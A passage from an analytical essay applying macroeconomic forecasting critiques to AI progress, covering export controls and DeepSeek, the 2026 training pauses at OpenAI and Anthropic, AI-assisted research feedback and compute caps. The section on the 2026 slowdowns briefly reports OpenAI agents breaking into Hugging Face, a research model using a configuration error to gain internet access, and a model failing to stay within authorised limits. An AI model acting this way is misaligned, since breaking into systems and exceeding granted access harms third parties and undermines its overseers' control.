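Developers' choice of benchmarks could have a similar effect on direct extrapolation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark, and worse on one that uses images, than their general capability scores implied. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Epoch AI's researchers call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. The researchers' formula for converting capability scores into time horizons is based on past models, so it would shift if developers began to train specifically for long software projects, even if compute did not change.

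### Export controls and Chinese developers

The American export controls come closest to a natural experiment on compute. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections to other chips. The rules allowed sales of the H800 to China until the government tightened them a year later.

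In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that rivalled leading American ones on many benchmarks. DeepSeek's technical report puts the final training run at about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or $5.6 million at rental prices. The model used only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and did much of its arithmetic at low precision. DeepSeek's engineers also reorganised the traffic between chips to suit the H800's slower connections, which they would have had less reason to do with H100s.

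If scarcity speeds up algorithmic progress, a compute cap would slow AI by less than a compute-chain model implies. If algorithms kept improving at their old pace while compute growth halved, the time horizon forecast for four years out would be about 160 hours, instead of the 54 hours implied by the fixed ratio that Whitfill and colleagues use.

But DeepSeek's efficiency has other explanations. Algorithms were improving quickly everywhere, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that V3 fitted the existing trend of falling costs. He estimated that the cost of training a model to a given ability falls about fourfold a year, and that V3 was about a factor of two behind American models that were a year older, so a cost eight times lower would have been normal. Amodei has an interest in the question because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he favours export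 controls, but the calculation does not depend on that.

DeepSeek had also used chips that were legal when Nvidia introduced them, so the controls may not have constrained it much by then. The $5.6 million leaves out earlier experiments, which drive algorithmic progress in a compute-chain model. OpenAI claimed to have evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. If so, some of the saving came from compute that OpenAI had used. DeepSeek became famous because it succeeded, so a fair test would include every developer that faced the same shortage.

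That test would compare the rate of algorithmic progress in China and elsewhere, before and after the controls. The comparison would still be flawed, because DeepSeek published its methods and developers with plenty of chips could adopt them. The episode is good evidence that suppliers and engineers adapt to the details of a rule, but it is poor evidence that scarcity raised the overall rate of progress and gives no usable estimate of any increase.

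### The slowdowns of 2026

In 2026 AI developers slowed some of their own work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also held back its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August. It paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October.

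In August Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments (the simulated settings in which models practise) for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such decisions were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

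Suppose that time horizons double every four months and that each pause stopped all progress at the company for as long as it lasted. The horizon would then be lower than it would otherwise have been by these amounts:

| Slowdown | Length | Reduction in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning pause, August | 2 weeks | 8% |
| OpenAI's training pause, September | 11 days | 6% |
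| Anthropic's pretraining delay, from November | At least 6 weeks | 21% |

METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide that similar measurements could not detect even the largest of these effects. A pause also lowers the trend's level once without affecting its slope, unless it changes how developers work afterwards.

The actual effects were probably smaller, because some research continued during every pause. OpenAI said its August pause "did not halt all research". Anthropic's smaller experiments will continue until January and make up some of the delay, and dozens of its engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety work. Anthropic is changing its split between training and experiments, which Whitfill and colleagues hold constant. By Leeper and Zha's standard, these were modest interventions, because each was short and none made a lasting change to how a company trains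 its models.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra affected a different relation, the one between public releases and the best internal models. Reuters reported in September that the company had dropped the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. As Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196*, OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November, so the public waited only weeks. But forecasters who fit a trend line to public releases assume that these follow the best internal models at a steady distance. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, reports that Anthropic has also pushed back its releases and that many employees at both companies think their most powerful models are no longer safe to release. If developers hold back more of their best work, the public trend will flatten while capability keeps growing.

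Calls for a slower pace have not yet produced a change of regime. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four largest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Eleven weeks later, Axios found no new laws and no real enforcement. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Californian proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors, and a revised federal bill, all of which are still proposals.

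Even a longer pause would be hard to learn from, because developers pause when their models alarm them. The pauses of 2026 fell in the same months as the bend in OpenAI's loss and the acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic. A forecaster who compared months with and without pauses might conclude that pausing speeds up AI. Haavelmo's price example illustrates the same problem, because news affected both the price and the buyers.

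### AI systems that do research

A government imposes a cap from outside the system. Automated research would change the relations from inside, with no policymaker deciding anything. Whitfill and colleagues assume that only experimental compute improves algorithms. To let AI systems help, suppose that their contribution multiplies the effective amount of research by A^φ, where A is again algorithmic efficiency and φ measures how much better algorithms add to research:

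dA/dt = kA^(1−β)(A^φ E)^λ.

If experimental compute E grows steadily, algorithmic progress settles at

g(A) = (λ/β)g(E)/(1 − r), where r = φλ/β.

The number r is the strength of the feedback. When r is zero, the equation is the one Whitfill and colleagues use. Algorithms improve twice as fast as that when r is 0.5, and ten times as fast when it is 0.9. Above 1, the rate never settles, and progress speeds up even if compute stays constant. A small error in r changes the rate much more when r is near 1 than when it is low.

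METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far that r is no longer close to zero. Its central estimate, a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's capability index, is hard to fit into a model with fixed parameters. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout and the effect of effective compute stayed the same, algorithms would have had to improve about 42-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold, which is above the top of Whitfill and colleagues' wide interval.

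METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across different choices of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, so the speed-up without AI would be about 1.2, and thought that other factors had contributed in late 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier years may have been unusually slow.

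Infobae also reports that Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up in October at up to 12 times. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, which seems reasonable given the gap between 12 and 1.9. Researchers who write code faster still have to wait for experiments, so a large speed-up for individuals can speed up the company only a little. For the same reason, r could rise if AI systems learn to choose better experiments, or stall if compute becomes the constraint.

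Some proposed policies act on r rather than compute. Amodei has suggested a 60-to-90-day wait before a developer can use a much stronger model to build the next one. A longer Chinese version of the UA.News article, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, describes another rule that would keep each new model out of capability research for its first 14 days. Whitfill and colleagues' equations contain no term for AI researchers, so they would predict no effect from either rule. Friedman's naive model would also predict no effect.

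### What if compute were capped?

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. A government that did this by capping compute would need a forecast of capability under the cap. Suppose the cap holds compute constant from now on and the horizon starts at 5 hours. The table shows what different assumptions imply.

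| Assumption | Horizon after four years |
|---|---|
| The trend continues regardless of compute | 580 hours |
| Horizon growth stays proportional to compute growth | 5 hours |
| Algorithms keep improving with constant compute, no feedback (r = 0) | 11 hours |
| The same with moderate feedback (r = 0.5) | 15 hours |
| The same with strong feedback (r = 1) | 43 hours |

The last three rows use the equation for algorithms, with progress starting at 3.5-fold a year and β set to 1 for illustration. The effect of effective compute on the horizon is set to reproduce the first row when compute stays on trend. The second row differs because its fixed ratio assumes that algorithmic progress adjusts to compute within months. Whitfill and colleagues justified this assumption by the fast growth of compute, which would stop under a cap. Without feedback, the rate of algorithmic progress would take about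 ten months to fall by half and would still be a sixth of its original value after four years. The simplified forecasting equation therefore fails for this policy even if every relation behind it is correct.

Friedman would ask why anybody should believe one row over another, since all of them fit steady growth in the past. The comparison of Llama and Qwen models held algorithms fixed, so it provides no evidence on β, λ or r, which produce the differences among the last three rows.

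Evidence on these parameters would have to come from changes in compute that were unrelated to how promising the next model looked. A fire at a chip factory or a delayed power connection would qualify if it left one developer short of compute and its competitors unaffected. Forecasters could then compare how fast each developer improved its algorithms. Developers could also learn about λ directly by randomly assigning different compute budgets to similar research teams. A compute-chain model would earn some trust if its builders recorded a forecast for such a shortage in advance and it proved more accurate than a forecast that the shortage would change nothing.

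This would still be evidence about temporary shortages. A developer that loses a data centre for three months expects its compute to recover, while one under a permanent cap does not. Applying McKay and Wolf's method would mean combining shortages of several lengths, including some that developers learned of in advance, to imitate the path of compute under a cap. This would work only if developers responded to that path and not to the reason for it. That is doubtful, because developers and investors would also take a legal cap as a sign of what governments may do next.

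Amodei prefers limits on capability to limits on compute, according to UA.News. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thinks that gains in compute efficiency, more than additional compute, account for much of the recent acceleration. If so, a cap on compute would not affect a large part of progress, at least at first, which is one argument for limiting capability instead. But a limit on capability has to rely on some measure, and developers could react to that measure as well.

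### Differences from macroeconomics

Very strong trends in AI can hide any shifts in the relationships between variables. American inflation moved so little after 1990 that predicting a constant rate was about as accurate as using any model. AI capability has risen almost every year, so predicting the same change as last year works much better for AI than for inflation. It is also harder to tell causes apart, because everything rises together. A change in behaviour that would be obvious in a steady series can look like ordinary variation in the growth of a fast-rising one.

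The AI records are also short. In Rudebusch's simulations, the standard stability test usually missed a change in policy even with 240 quarters of data. OpenAI's loss series contains only 13 models. If forecasters test relations in AI data for stability and find no shift, they will have learned almost nothing about whether one occurred.

Governments redefine price indexes only occasionally, and mostly in small ways, whereas AI researchers replace their benchmarks every year or two. AI companies also control much of the data. A central bank would have a similar problem if it relied on national accounts from the firms it was regulating. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's explanation that publishing the causes of the speed-up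 would give other developers a roadmap for going faster.

Finally, economists could study the Federal Reserve's rule because one committee chose one interest rate, but a handful of companies and governments set the pace of AI, and each watches the others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that developers may all prefer to slow down but fear doing it alone. The effect of one company's pause therefore depends on whether its rivals follow, and a relation estimated from pauses by single companies would not hold for a joint pause.

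Because there are only a few AI developers, forecasters can ask them what they would do under a cap. METR's staff have already spent eleven weeks inside one of these companies, interviewing researchers and reading internal data. The developers' answers may be self-serving, but economists in the 1970s, including Lucas, had nothing comparable and had to infer the expectations of millions of households from their spending.
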